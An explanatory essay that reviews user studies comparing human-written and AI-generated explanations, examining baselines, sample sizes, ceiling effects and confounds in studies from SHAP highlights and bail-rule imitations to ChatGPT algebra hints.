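| None | 46.6% |
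| Words that raised or lowered the model's score (SHAP) | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% |

The SHAP highlights significantly reduced accuracy, almost to the level of guessing. Highlighting the sentences closest in meaning to the summary raised accuracy and cut the average time on hard questions from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. On easy questions, people could simply follow the model, which was always right, and the highlights made no significant difference.

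When asked whether the highlights were helpful, most participants in every group that saw them said yes, including those whose accuracy had suffered. Participants were not asked how confident they were in their answers, though Chen and Talwalkar later wrote that the explanations had made people more confident.

A likely reason for the harm is that SHAP explains the model's score, which was useless for the hard questions. For example, one summary was about a volcano in Chile, and only the right article mentioned that river levels had risen. The SHAP highlights did not clearly mark this detail. People who saw the SHAP highlights were also the most likely to complain of too much highlighting.

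Highlights could distract experts from the relevant details in the same way, but the numbers probably don't apply to peer review. A senior reviewer knows the field, and several candidates may be suitable for one paper, whereas Kim and colleagues edited the summaries so that only one article fitted. The most successful highlights also suited the stand-in task especially well, because finding the matching sentences nearly answers the question, whereas a scientist whose papers share sentences with a submission is not necessarily the best person to review it. Kim and colleagues recommend the task as a first test for promising methods, before more realistic tests.

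### Training people on a new task

A researcher can choose a task that is new to everyone and train all the participants, instead of asking lay people to stand in for experts. The experiments with invented animals and artificial time series described earlier did this to remove the effect of prior knowledge.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that come close to this design but use more realistic topics. Warren and colleagues showed participants the decisions of a simulated app that gave advice about drink-driving, then asked them to predict its decisions in new cases. Counterfactual explanations improved participants' understanding more than causal explanations or no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues simulated an app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. Neither counterfactual explanations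 nor similar examples improved participants' knowledge of the topic, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

In this design, participants start with about the same knowledge, so differences in skill are less likely to hide the effect of an explanation. The results are most relevant to people who are new to a job and are a poorer guide to how experienced people will behave. A diabetes nurse might notice a dangerous dose that someone with half an hour of training would accept, so lay participants may rely on wrong advice more than nurses would. The nurse might also ignore an explanation that a beginner would study carefully, and then the experiment would overstate its benefit to nurses.

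### Expertise is no guarantee

Few studies give experts and novices the same explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* did so with ten novices and ten experts in machine learning, who used software for training models without programming. They had to produce and interpret three kinds of charts explaining a model. At least 80% of the participants completed each task. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts more often found the explanations incomplete.

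The study did not measure whether either group made better decisions. Its experts also had expertise in machine learning, which is different from expertise in medicine or fraud. A radiologist may recognise a tumour but not know what a heat map represents, while a programmer may understand the heat map but not recognise the tumour. A paper that reports results from "experts" should state their field.

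In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether people with legal knowledge would accept a misleading explanation. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the person will flee or commit another crime if released on bail. All the students were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They most often wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender.

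The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students considered most relevant. They also produced three sets of simple rules that imitated the model, each agreeing with it on more than 97% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

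| Rules shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Imitation | No | No | 70% |
| Imitation | No | Yes | 88% |

The imitations could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant are correlated with them, so a rule based on those facts can produce nearly the same outputs. The students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most still trusted a model that they would have rejected if they had seen its actual rules.

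Each group had only about ten people, and 9.1% probably means one student out of eleven, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is so large that chance is still an unlikely explanation. However, law students are not judges, and there was no lay group, so the experiment can't show whether legal knowledge made people easier or harder to mislead. The students judged the rules sensibly by the standards they had been taught. They were misled because nothing on the screen showed that the rules were not the model's own, and their legal knowledge could not reveal this.

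The researchers also let six other students explore the model by requesting different explanations, including ones based on race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. This suggests that experts may do better when they can ask their own questions, though six people are too few to be sure.

### Two experts in each condition

Experts are hard to recruit, and researchers sometimes spread them over too many conditions. Delaney and colleagues criticise a study by Akula and colleagues that compared a new method of explaining image classifications with several others. The study appears to have divided 20 machine-learning experts among ten conditions, two to each. With five test images per person, the result for the new method was based on ten answers. Delaney and colleagues think an experiment with ten conditions would need several hundred participants.

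Results based on only ten answers per method can be misleading. Suppose that ten methods are equally good and that every answer has a 70% chance of being right. Each method has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten answers right, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one method will do so. The researcher would therefore probably find a "best" method with a score of 90% or more, even though the methods don't differ. The risk is greater when the ten answers come from only two people.

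Delaney and colleagues also point out that all participants may have seen the same five test images, which could happen to suit one method. The training also asked participants to consider alternative classifications, which may have favoured methods that give counterfactual explanations. More participants would not have solved either problem.

With only 20 experts, a researcher could compare two conditions instead of ten, or have every expert work in each condition on different cases. The fraud study took the second approach and collected 3,500 decisions from three analysts in its larger experiment. The data show fairly precisely how those three analysts, the company's entire team for the job, worked. But they may differ from fraud analysts elsewhere, and collecting more decisions from the same three would not show whether they do.

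Many researchers give such limits little attention. Peters and Carman found that 88.2% of the 220 studies gave no reason for their sample size, such as a calculation of the number of people needed or a limit on the number available. They also classified 68.2% as drawing conclusions that went beyond the people studied, and most of those had not justified their sample size. Of the 152 studies of lay users, 107 showed no sign of having checked whether participants had a technical background, which can affect how people respond to explanations.

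The 68.2% figure partly reflects how researchers write. A paper counted as overgeneralising if it had a single sentence such as "People prefer item-centric" explanations, even if the rest was more careful. Peters and Carman suggest writing that "participants preferred" such explanations, which is more accurate but doesn't improve the experiment.

They also found no significant link between broader conclusions and larger samples among the quantitative studies (p = 0.061) and took this as a sign that many of the broad conclusions lacked support. This argument is weak because the studies with broader conclusions tended to have larger samples, and the difference became significant when they left out papers that had not yet passed peer review (p = 0.027). The missing justifications are a clearer problem because, without them, readers can't tell whether a study that found no effect was large enough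 to detect one.

However, sample size alone is a poor measure of what a study can show. Peters and Carman excluded studies with five or fewer participants as too small to be valid, which would rule out both fraud experiments. A study with a thousand online participants could estimate the average effect on lay people much more precisely, but it could not show how professional analysts use explanations in their own work.

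## Collecting human-written explanations for comparison

In the invented X-ray study, a radiologist's reasons raised the doctors' accuracy by 8 points, while the program's reasons raised it by 2. The gap depends on who the radiologist was, how long they spent on each reason and what the researcher asked them for. If a trainee had written the reasons while rushing through 20 X-rays at the end of a shift, they might not have raised accuracy at all, and the program's reasons would then have looked good by comparison.

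### Three kinds of human explanation

Suppose a radiologist writes that clouding in the lower left lung points to pneumonia. The radiologist could have written that sentence for any of three tasks set by the researcher, and each task supports a different comparison.

| What the writer explains | What the writer works from | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Why the right answer is right | The case and the confirmed answer | A model's reasons for the same answer |
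| How the writer reached a decision | The case alone | A model's account of how it reached its own output |
| What a model is doing | Many of the model's inputs and outputs | An automatic description of the same model |

People can give good reasons for the right answer without describing how anyone reached it. Researchers can use those reasons to test whether a model gives readers better grounds for a diagnosis than a radiologist does, but not to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If an X-ray program relies on the mark a portable scanner leaves on the image, an accurate explanation of its output mentions that mark. Most doctors would therefore rate the accurate explanation below a radiologist's remark about clouding.

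### How the writers affect the result

Most of the well-known comparisons use reasons for the right answer, partly because researchers can reuse collections of explanations that online workers have already written. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared three such collections with explanations by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Two of the collections, CoS-E and ECQA, contain explanations of the answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The third, e-SNLI, contains explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

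The collections differ greatly in quality. One question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and the correct answer is "meow". The CoS-E explanation, "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", doesn't support that answer. The ECQA explanation mentions that cats communicate by meowing and rules out the other options.

GPT-3 received each item with its correct answer, plus 8 to 24 examples of explained answers to imitate. Three raters then saw the item, the answer, the human-written explanation and GPT-3's explanation, and chose the better explanation or called it a tie. The researchers ran this comparison three times. In the first run, GPT-3 imitated examples from the workers' collection. In the second, it imitated examples the researchers had carefully written. In the third, it generated five explanations per item and a filter picked one.

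| Collection (GPT-3 preferred / worker preferred) | Workers' examples | Researchers' examples | Best of five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 7.2% | 93.5% / 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 44.5% | 70.1% / 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 49.6% | 43.2% / 49.9% |

With the workers' examples, GPT-3 beat CoS-E, the weakest collection, but clearly lost to the other two, including e-SNLI. A study that tested only one collection could therefore have found the model either better or worse than people at explaining, depending on which collection it used.

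The workers' explanations stayed the same in all three rounds, so GPT-3's rise came entirely from changes on GPT-3's side. In the second round, GPT-3 benefited from 115 researcher-written explanations to imitate, while the human explanations were still ordinary crowd work. Nobody tested GPT-3 against explanations written by the researchers for the same items, so the experiment shows how it compared with online workers but not with careful writers.

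In the third round, GPT-3 wrote five drafts per question and a filter chose one, an advantage the workers never had. For the everyday questions, all three raters accepted GPT-3's first draft, generated by always taking the most probable next word, 46.3% of the time. They accepted at least one of the five drafts for 79.5% of the questions, even though the four extra drafts were individually worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained the filter on earlier raters' judgments, so it had learned what such raters accept. Workers might also have improved if they had written five explanations and submitted the best one. GPT-3 clearly won the filtered ECQA comparison overall, but the raters hardly agreed about individual questions (0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the data don't show on which questions its explanations were better.

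### Easy and hard cases

The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of writers. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) collected new explanations from online workers for fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about affording a new car in which either Katrina or Monica completes "_ had a high paying job". Each worker had to write a general if-then rule, with X and Y in place of the two options, which kept the explanations similar in form and stopped them from giving away the answer. A 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote rules in the same format after seeing five of the workers' rules. Workers never judged their own explanations.

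To rank the sentences by difficulty, the researchers trained a smaller model on them and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. On 100 easy sentences, GPT-3's rules supported the answer about as well as the workers' rules did, but the workers' rules won on generality 20 percentage points more often. On 100 hard sentences, the workers' rules led by 38 points on generality and 40 on support for the answer. In one hard sentence, someone picks a T-shirt over a sweater because it is hot outside. The worker's rule was that people choose the cooler garment in hot weather, while GPT-3's was "If X is hot, then Y should be worn."

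The workers also found the hard sentences difficult, and only about two-thirds of the rules they wrote for these sentences were general enough. Saha and colleagues discarded sentences when the writer disagreed with the official answer. This removes mislabelled sentences, but it may also remove some that people would have explained badly, so the workers' lead on hard sentences could be slightly overstated.

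Newer models have surpassed GPT-3, and newer comparisons tend to favour the models more. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues in which readers could prefer a language model's explanations to those of experts, often because the model's were more concise. For explanations of unusual images, *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) reports that 70.8% of model-generated explanations agreed more than moderately with human-written ones. Agreement is a poor measure of quality, however, because a model's explanation would score badly if it was different from the human one but better.

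Studies of the latest models often leave out the human baseline. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained a model's output, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. A paragraph by a data scientist might have raised both ratings as much or more.

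### When experts describe their own thinking

Experts may give wrong answers when a researcher asks how they reach decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which something changed people's behaviour without their being able to report it. In one, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not for pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were just noise, but they did not describe themselves as less frightened when asked.

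Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often name whatever cause seems plausible, and are right when that happens to be the real cause. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined which mental processes people can't report, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. Researchers still dispute how often people misreport their reasons. But an expert's account can be sincere, fluent and mistaken, so it doesn't prove how the expert decided. The same is true of a model's account of its own decision.

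A language model might therefore be able to describe what experts do better than the experts can. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using conversations from online maths lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to work out how the experts think.

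They then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring maths, of whom 456 remained after exclusions. Four groups each read a different guide, and a fifth group read none. Everyone replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the expert's score minus the novice's score for the same mistake, averaged over usefulness and caring.

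| Guide the novices read | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| By GPT-4o, from the conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

The last guide reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' guide did, which was statistically significant. About four-fifths of this difference came from caring, where the guides differed by 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant (p = 0.65). GPT-4o's guide had a separate step for acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of its readers' replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guide listed encouragement as one of ten options.

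The title claims more than the experiment shows. GPT-4o's guide made novices sound kinder, but nobody measured whether pupils learned more. GPT-4o's guide was based on 320 conversations that included the experts' actual replies, while the human guide was based on interviews. A teacher who read the same conversations might also have noticed how often experts begin with praise. Without the conversations, GPT-4o's guide did no better than the human one.

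A different human-written text would also have been a stronger baseline. When GPT-4o itself replied to the pupils, its replies based on two web pages of general teaching tips did not differ significantly in overall quality from those based on its best guide, though the replies based on the web pages scored lower on usefulness.

Cho and colleagues did check several other weaknesses. Scoring the replies with a second model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results. Eight experienced tutors, who did not know where the replies came from, ranked a sample much as GPT-4o had (a correlation of 0.71), although they agreed with it less on usefulness (0.54). The part of the study without novices gave similar results with two Claude models from late 2025, but the experts' guide did better with an older and weaker Claude model.

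### When people edit the image instead

People can explain a model's error by editing its input instead of writing. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to explain why a model had misread 50 handwritten digits. Each student saw the image with the model's wrong label and the right one, then used an on-screen pen and eraser to change the image so that the model would label it correctly. The edited images are counterfactual explanations, and four automatic methods also produced counterfactuals for the same digits.

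Three of the four methods changed the images much less than the students did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes, and they changed the images less than the other students but still more than those three methods. In a pilot with five people and simple drawings, the model had misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the methods made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

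The students' digits also looked more like typical examples of the right digit. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer such explanations, but the students only produced explanations and never chose between them or used them. The pen may also account for part of the difference, because it can't make tiny adjustments to shades of grey. The students knew only two labels for each image, not how the model worked, so in effect they showed what a 5 looks like. That is closer to giving a reason for the right answer than to describing the model.

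Before measuring the edits, the researchers averaged all the students' versions of each digit into a single image. Averaging can't explain the finding that people make larger changes, because the averaged image can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, which may have made the human explanations look more typical than any one student's drawing.

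### Describing what happens inside a model

Descriptions of a model's neurons are easier to check. A neuron is a unit inside the network with a numerical activation that rises and falls with the input. If a neuron is described as responding to words about deadlines, a researcher can test whether its activation rises on new text that contains such words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older model, and paid contractors to write descriptions as a baseline. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

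A year later, automatic descriptions had overtaken human-written ones. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated descriptions for all 458,752 neurons of this type in a small Llama model. They scored each description by having another model predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, and human-written descriptions of a subset of the neurons averaged 0.55.

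But each automatic description was the best of 25 drafts, chosen with the same kind of score. Drafts can vary widely; five descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and only the best one mentioned that the neuron responds to word fragments like "ab". If people had also written 25 drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, they might well have closed a gap of 0.06.

Human descriptions have since become less common as a baseline, because nobody can write hundreds of thousands of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that language models' explanations of such internal features resemble people's, and researchers now mostly generate and score explanations automatically. People more often judge explanations than write them. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), three online raters checked descriptions against 180 inputs per neuron.

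People still help to explain individual outputs. In *CafGa* (2025), users group the words of a prompt into meaningful phrases, and a program estimates how much each phrase affected the output. Readers preferred these explanations to those of two fully automatic methods 64% of the time. This shows that people group words in ways that other people like, but it doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate.

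### Length, polish, answers and labels

Even with good writers and equal numbers of drafts, human and model explanations usually differ in other ways that affect readers, such as length. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that people's ratings of explanations rose with the number of words (a correlation of 0.46). The same people gave their highest ratings to explanations that could not have been correct about the user's tastes or the way the system worked. But Li and colleagues' readers liked the model's explanations for being concise. Giving people and models the same word limit from the start is better than trimming every text to the same length afterwards, which could remove the details that made one of them useful.

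Polish can also affect the result. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to find human-written scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a language model had improved them, although the underlying content came from the same human authors. *Writing Better Software Explanations* also describes work by Kabir and colleagues in which a model's answers to programming questions were often wrong, yet users sometimes preferred them because they read well. Wiegreffe and colleagues told raters to ignore minor grammar and spelling mistakes, but raters' overall acceptance of an explanation still correlated more with its grammar (0.31) than with whether it added anything new (0.05). A researcher can reduce this problem by having the same editor correct both sets of texts.

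A third difference is whether readers accept the answer that the text explains. In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with its answer, so they gave GPT-3 the correct answer, told raters to assume it was correct and hid the other options. Using only the questions that a model gets right would also solve the problem, but it would leave out the hard ones. Fixing the answer put ECQA at a slight disadvantage, because its explanations discuss options that raters couldn't see. It also meant that GPT-3 sometimes explained answers it would not have given, so the results don't measure how well it explains its own decisions.

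Explanations also influence how people judge answers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when a language model argued for or against an answer. A persuasive explanation can therefore make a doubtful answer look right and then be rated highly for explaining it.

Readers may also judge a text by its supposed author. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people read research summaries written by a person, edited by a model or generated by a model. When they knew the source, they rated the fully generated summaries lowest for quality. But knowing the source also raised ratings of trust and quality for every type of summary, whereas earlier studies had found that disclosing the use of AI lowers them. Because researchers don't know which way the bias will go, they can't correct for it and should normally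 hide the source. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) used AI often, but the labels still swayed their judgments of arguments, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to prevent the bias.

If the finished product will carry a label such as "written by AI", the label needs its own test. The researcher can show each text, whoever wrote it, to some readers with a human label and to others with an AI label. This separates the effect of the text from that of the label. Some of the labels will be false, so the researcher has to tell the readers about the deception afterwards. Readers also have to notice the label. In *Label Over Logic?*, 82% of readers identified it correctly overall, but only 67% did when it said that an AI had written the text with human help.

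### A procedure for a fair baseline

A researcher who wants to compare the X-ray program's reasons with those of radiologists could proceed as follows.

1. Write instructions that match the question. To find out whose reasons help doctors more, ask the radiologists for evidence in the image that supports a given diagnosis, not for an account of their own thinking.
2. Before anyone writes, draw the X-rays at random from those the program will meet in practice, including difficult ones. Use the same diagnosis for both explanations of an X-ray. Keep the cases that a radiologist struggles to explain.
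3. Recruit several radiologists and have at least two write about each X-ray, because a single writer's habits could decide the result. Report their training, their pay and the time they spent.
4. Give the radiologists whatever the program gets, such as patient notes and sample explanations, and set the same format and word limit for both.
5. Take one draft from each source, or take the same number from each and let one person choose the best without knowing who wrote them.
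6. Have one editor correct the language of all the texts, and ask a radiologist who wrote none of them to check that the meaning is unchanged. Record factual errors but leave them in.
7. Show the texts to new readers in random order and without naming the source. At the end, ask the readers who they think wrote each text, since they may have guessed.
8. If readers rate the texts, ask about separate qualities as well as overall preference. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that an older model beat its successor on arithmetic and consistency, which a single overall score would have hidden.
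9. Report the results separately for easy and hard X-rays and for each radiologist, along with the length of the texts. In the statistical analysis, allow for differences between writers as well as between readers and cases.

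## Whether human or model explanations help people more

After collecting good human-written explanations, a researcher still has to test whether they help people more than a model's do. In the comparisons between GPT-3 and online workers, raters only judged which text was better. Fewer experiments have measured what readers did afterwards, such as how many questions they answered correctly. Human explanations helped more in some of these experiments, the model's helped more in others, and some showed no clear difference. The design of the experiment often explains the result better than who wrote the explanations.

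### Expert explanations and an AI no better than its users

In many early experiments with AI advice, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight such studies, on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting house prices. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people using its advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. In pilot studies, people working alone classified beer reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy, and book reviews with 85%. The researchers then chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI classified 84% of them correctly. On 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people scored 67% and the AI 65%. Someone who always copies the AI then does about as well as someone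 who ignores it, so to achieve complementary performance, people have to work out case by case when to follow its advice. For the reviews, the researchers also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always copying the AI.

The main experiments had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition. One group in each task worked alone. The baseline group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to reflect how often the AI was right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked for each side. Bansal and colleagues meant these "expert" highlights as an upper bound on the quality of explanations. For the LSAT questions, they found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so humans wrote them all.

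On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people shown the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding LIME's highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different from 89% (p = 0.24). Replacing LIME's highlights with the expert's made no significant difference for beer reviews (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43). People with AI help also did better than both the AI and people alone on the book reviews and the LSAT questions, but they did not do significantly better in any task with any kind of explanation than with just the AI's answer and confidence.

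Confidence scores are a demanding baseline because people can already use them to judge when to trust the AI. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident, but only 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone copied its answers on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the usual accuracy of 82%. This simple rule would give them a score of 89% without any explanation, the same as the real participants with confidence scores. The calculation assumes that the low-confidence reviews were no harder for people than the others.

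Explanations changed how people used the advice. Participants who saw an explanation of only the AI's answer tended to do better where the AI was right. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, they did worse where it was wrong, so the overall effect was close to zero. But on the book reviews, they did about 5 points better than the confidence group where the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough for people to learn to rely on it less.

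Participants liked the expert's highlights more, even though they did not measurably benefit from them. On the beer reviews, 53% said the expert's highlights had helped them, compared with 38% for LIME's highlights in the same format. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers neither planned nor reported a statistical test of these ratings.

The human explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested were probably not an upper bound, though. A single author marked all the highlights for the reviews, and nobody checked whether another careful reader would have chosen different phrases. The human-written explanations also argued for the AI's answer when it was wrong. The LSAT book explained only the correct answers, so an author wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone. This kept the AI's answers the same in every condition, which a fair comparison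 requires. But a real expert who saw a wrong answer would normally say so, or at least point to the weak step in the argument.

An explanation could also add little because participants could read each review in seconds and judge it for themselves. Of the participants whose strategy descriptions the researchers analysed, only 17 mentioned using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Researchers have since reanalysed the data to estimate how much any explanation could have added.

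### Critiques and fact checks

An explanation of why an answer is wrong may be more useful to someone checking it than an argument in its favour. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to write such critiques. Their evaluators looked for flaws in summaries of long texts. One group worked without help, while another saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt or edit them.

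In some of the summaries, the writer had planted a flaw and described it separately, so the researchers knew what the evaluators should find. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques that evaluators wrote with help to be valid, and 73% of those written without it, so evaluators were not just accepting everything the model suggested. The help did not noticeably change how long the work took, apart from the time needed to write down more critiques.

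Saunders and colleagues did not give evaluators any human critiques in the main experiment, so it shows only that model critiques are better than no critiques. They compared human and model critiques in a separate set of ratings, where raters judged the human critiques helpful substantially more often. A third group in the main experiment could have seen eight critiques by other evaluators. That group might have found even more of the planted flaws than the group with model critiques, or the same number, since a second reader often catches something, whether that reader is a person or a model.

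*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) directly compared fact checks of political headlines by people and by a language model. It measured discernment, or how well participants separated true headlines from false ones, both in what they believed and in what they were willing to share. Human fact checks improved both, while the model's did not significantly improve either, although the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

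That 90% leaves out the true headlines, which matter just as much for discernment. A fact check contains a verdict as well as reasons, and the human and model verdicts may not have been equally accurate or definite. The experiment is good evidence that people's fact checks helped more as a whole, but it can't show whether their explanations were better. To isolate the explanations, researchers would have to use only headlines on which both sources reach the same verdict.

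*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on misinformation, describes an experiment in which explanations came without a separate verdict. Online workers judged whether short statements were true or false, such as that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing. Some also saw an explanation by E-BART, a language model trained to check statements against evidence from Wikipedia. Others saw the reference explanation from E-BART's training data, or both explanations. Ten workers judged each statement, and the researchers also calculated how often the majority was right.

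| What the workers saw | Individual judgments correct | Majority of ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 70% | 83% |
| Statement and E-BART's explanation | 73% | 90% |
| Statement and reference explanation | 64% | 65% |
| Statement and both explanations | 64% | 71% |

GPT-3 generated the reference explanations, so the experiment compared the output of two models and doesn't show that a model explained better than human experts. Calling a condition "reference" or "ground truth" doesn't mean that a person wrote the text or that the text is good. For example, neither the reference explanation nor E-BART's made clear that Henry III did not become king at the age of two.

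Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 17 points with E-BART's explanations, but by only one point with the reference explanations. A majority vote corrects mistakes when different people make them on different statements. The workers who saw the reference explanations probably made the same mistakes on the same statements, because they had all read the same misleading text.

The statistical tests are hard to reconcile with the percentages. Soprano reports the 3-point gap between E-BART's explanations and none as significant, but not the 6-point gap between the reference explanations and none. The thesis also lists a significant difference between the last two conditions, even though their individual accuracy was the same. Perhaps the tests compared how often workers answered "true" rather than how often they were right. In the journal version, *A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain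 Truthfulness of Statements*, Roitero, Soprano and Demartini more cautiously call E-BART's explanations "competitive with" the reference ones.

### Two experiments with algebra hints

Teaching allows a cleaner comparison of explanations, because learners can take a test afterwards without help. *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2023) compared hints from an early version of ChatGPT with hints that undergraduates with tutoring experience had written for an existing teaching program. The 77 online participants answered three algebra questions, practised on five problems with hints available, and then answered the same three questions again.

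| Lesson and source of hints | First test | Second test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra, human | 59.7% | 84.3% | 24.6 |
| Elementary algebra, ChatGPT | 74.7% | 85.8% | 11.1 |
| Intermediate algebra, human | 50.9% | 74.6% | 23.7 |
| Intermediate algebra, ChatGPT | 80.1% | 81.8% | 1.7 |

Participants gained significantly more with human hints in both lessons (p = 0.038 each time). But those with ChatGPT's hints scored higher on the second test in both lessons, and gained less because they had started higher.

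A group that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, while one that starts at 51% can gain 49. This ceiling effect would have favoured the human hints in intermediate algebra even if the hints had been equally good. With only three questions on a test, some people also score low the first time through bad luck or a careless slip, and they tend to do better the second time without learning anything. A group with more of these people will show a larger gain. Pardos acknowledges that the intermediate groups were unequal at the start (p = 0.003) and that one of them was near the ceiling. The elementary groups were treated as equal because their 15-point difference was not significant (p = 0.16), but with about 20 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily fail to reach significance and still distort the result.

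The hints also differed in form. ChatGPT gave one complete worked solution per problem, while the human tutors could break a problem into several hints and smaller questions. Even if the human hints were better, the advantage might come from their step-by-step format, which a model can also produce if asked. This experiment also had no group without hints, so some of the gain in every group could have come from practice and from learning which answers were right.

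Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, repeated the experiment with more people. They added harder subjects, college algebra and statistics, which gave participants more room to improve. They also added a control group that learned whether its answers were right but saw no worked hints. After exclusions, 274 people remained.

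| Hints | First test | Second test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
| Human | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |

This time the ChatGPT group gained more than the human-hint group, but again the group that gained more had started lower. The ChatGPT group started lower partly because more of its members happened to get college algebra, the hardest subject, but it also started lower within each of the four subjects. With the subjects weighted equally, both groups finished at about 62%. The difference in gains is therefore weak evidence of which hints were better.

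ChatGPT's hints led to significantly larger gains than no hints (p = 0.011), while the human hints narrowly missed significance (p = 0.087). The direct comparison between the two kinds of hints was far from significant (p = 0.416), so these results don't show that ChatGPT's hints were better than the human ones.

The researchers also removed ChatGPT's faulty hints before learners saw them. Reviewers rejected 12 of 40 hints in the first experiment and an average of 24 of 75 in the second, all for wrong answers or wrong working. The researchers dropped the questions along with the hints, so participants practised only on problems that ChatGPT had solved. Human tutors may have been most useful on the dropped problems. Without this filtering, learners would have seen errors in nearly a third of ChatGPT's explanations.

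The comparison still has some value, because editors had checked the human hints too, and checking one of ChatGPT's took only about 38 seconds, so a publisher could feasibly do it. But the results apply only to ChatGPT hints that a person has filtered. In a separate check, Pardos and Bhandari generated ten solutions per problem and kept the most common answer, which reduced the error rate to 2% or less in algebra and 13% in statistics.

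### Why equivalence needs its own test

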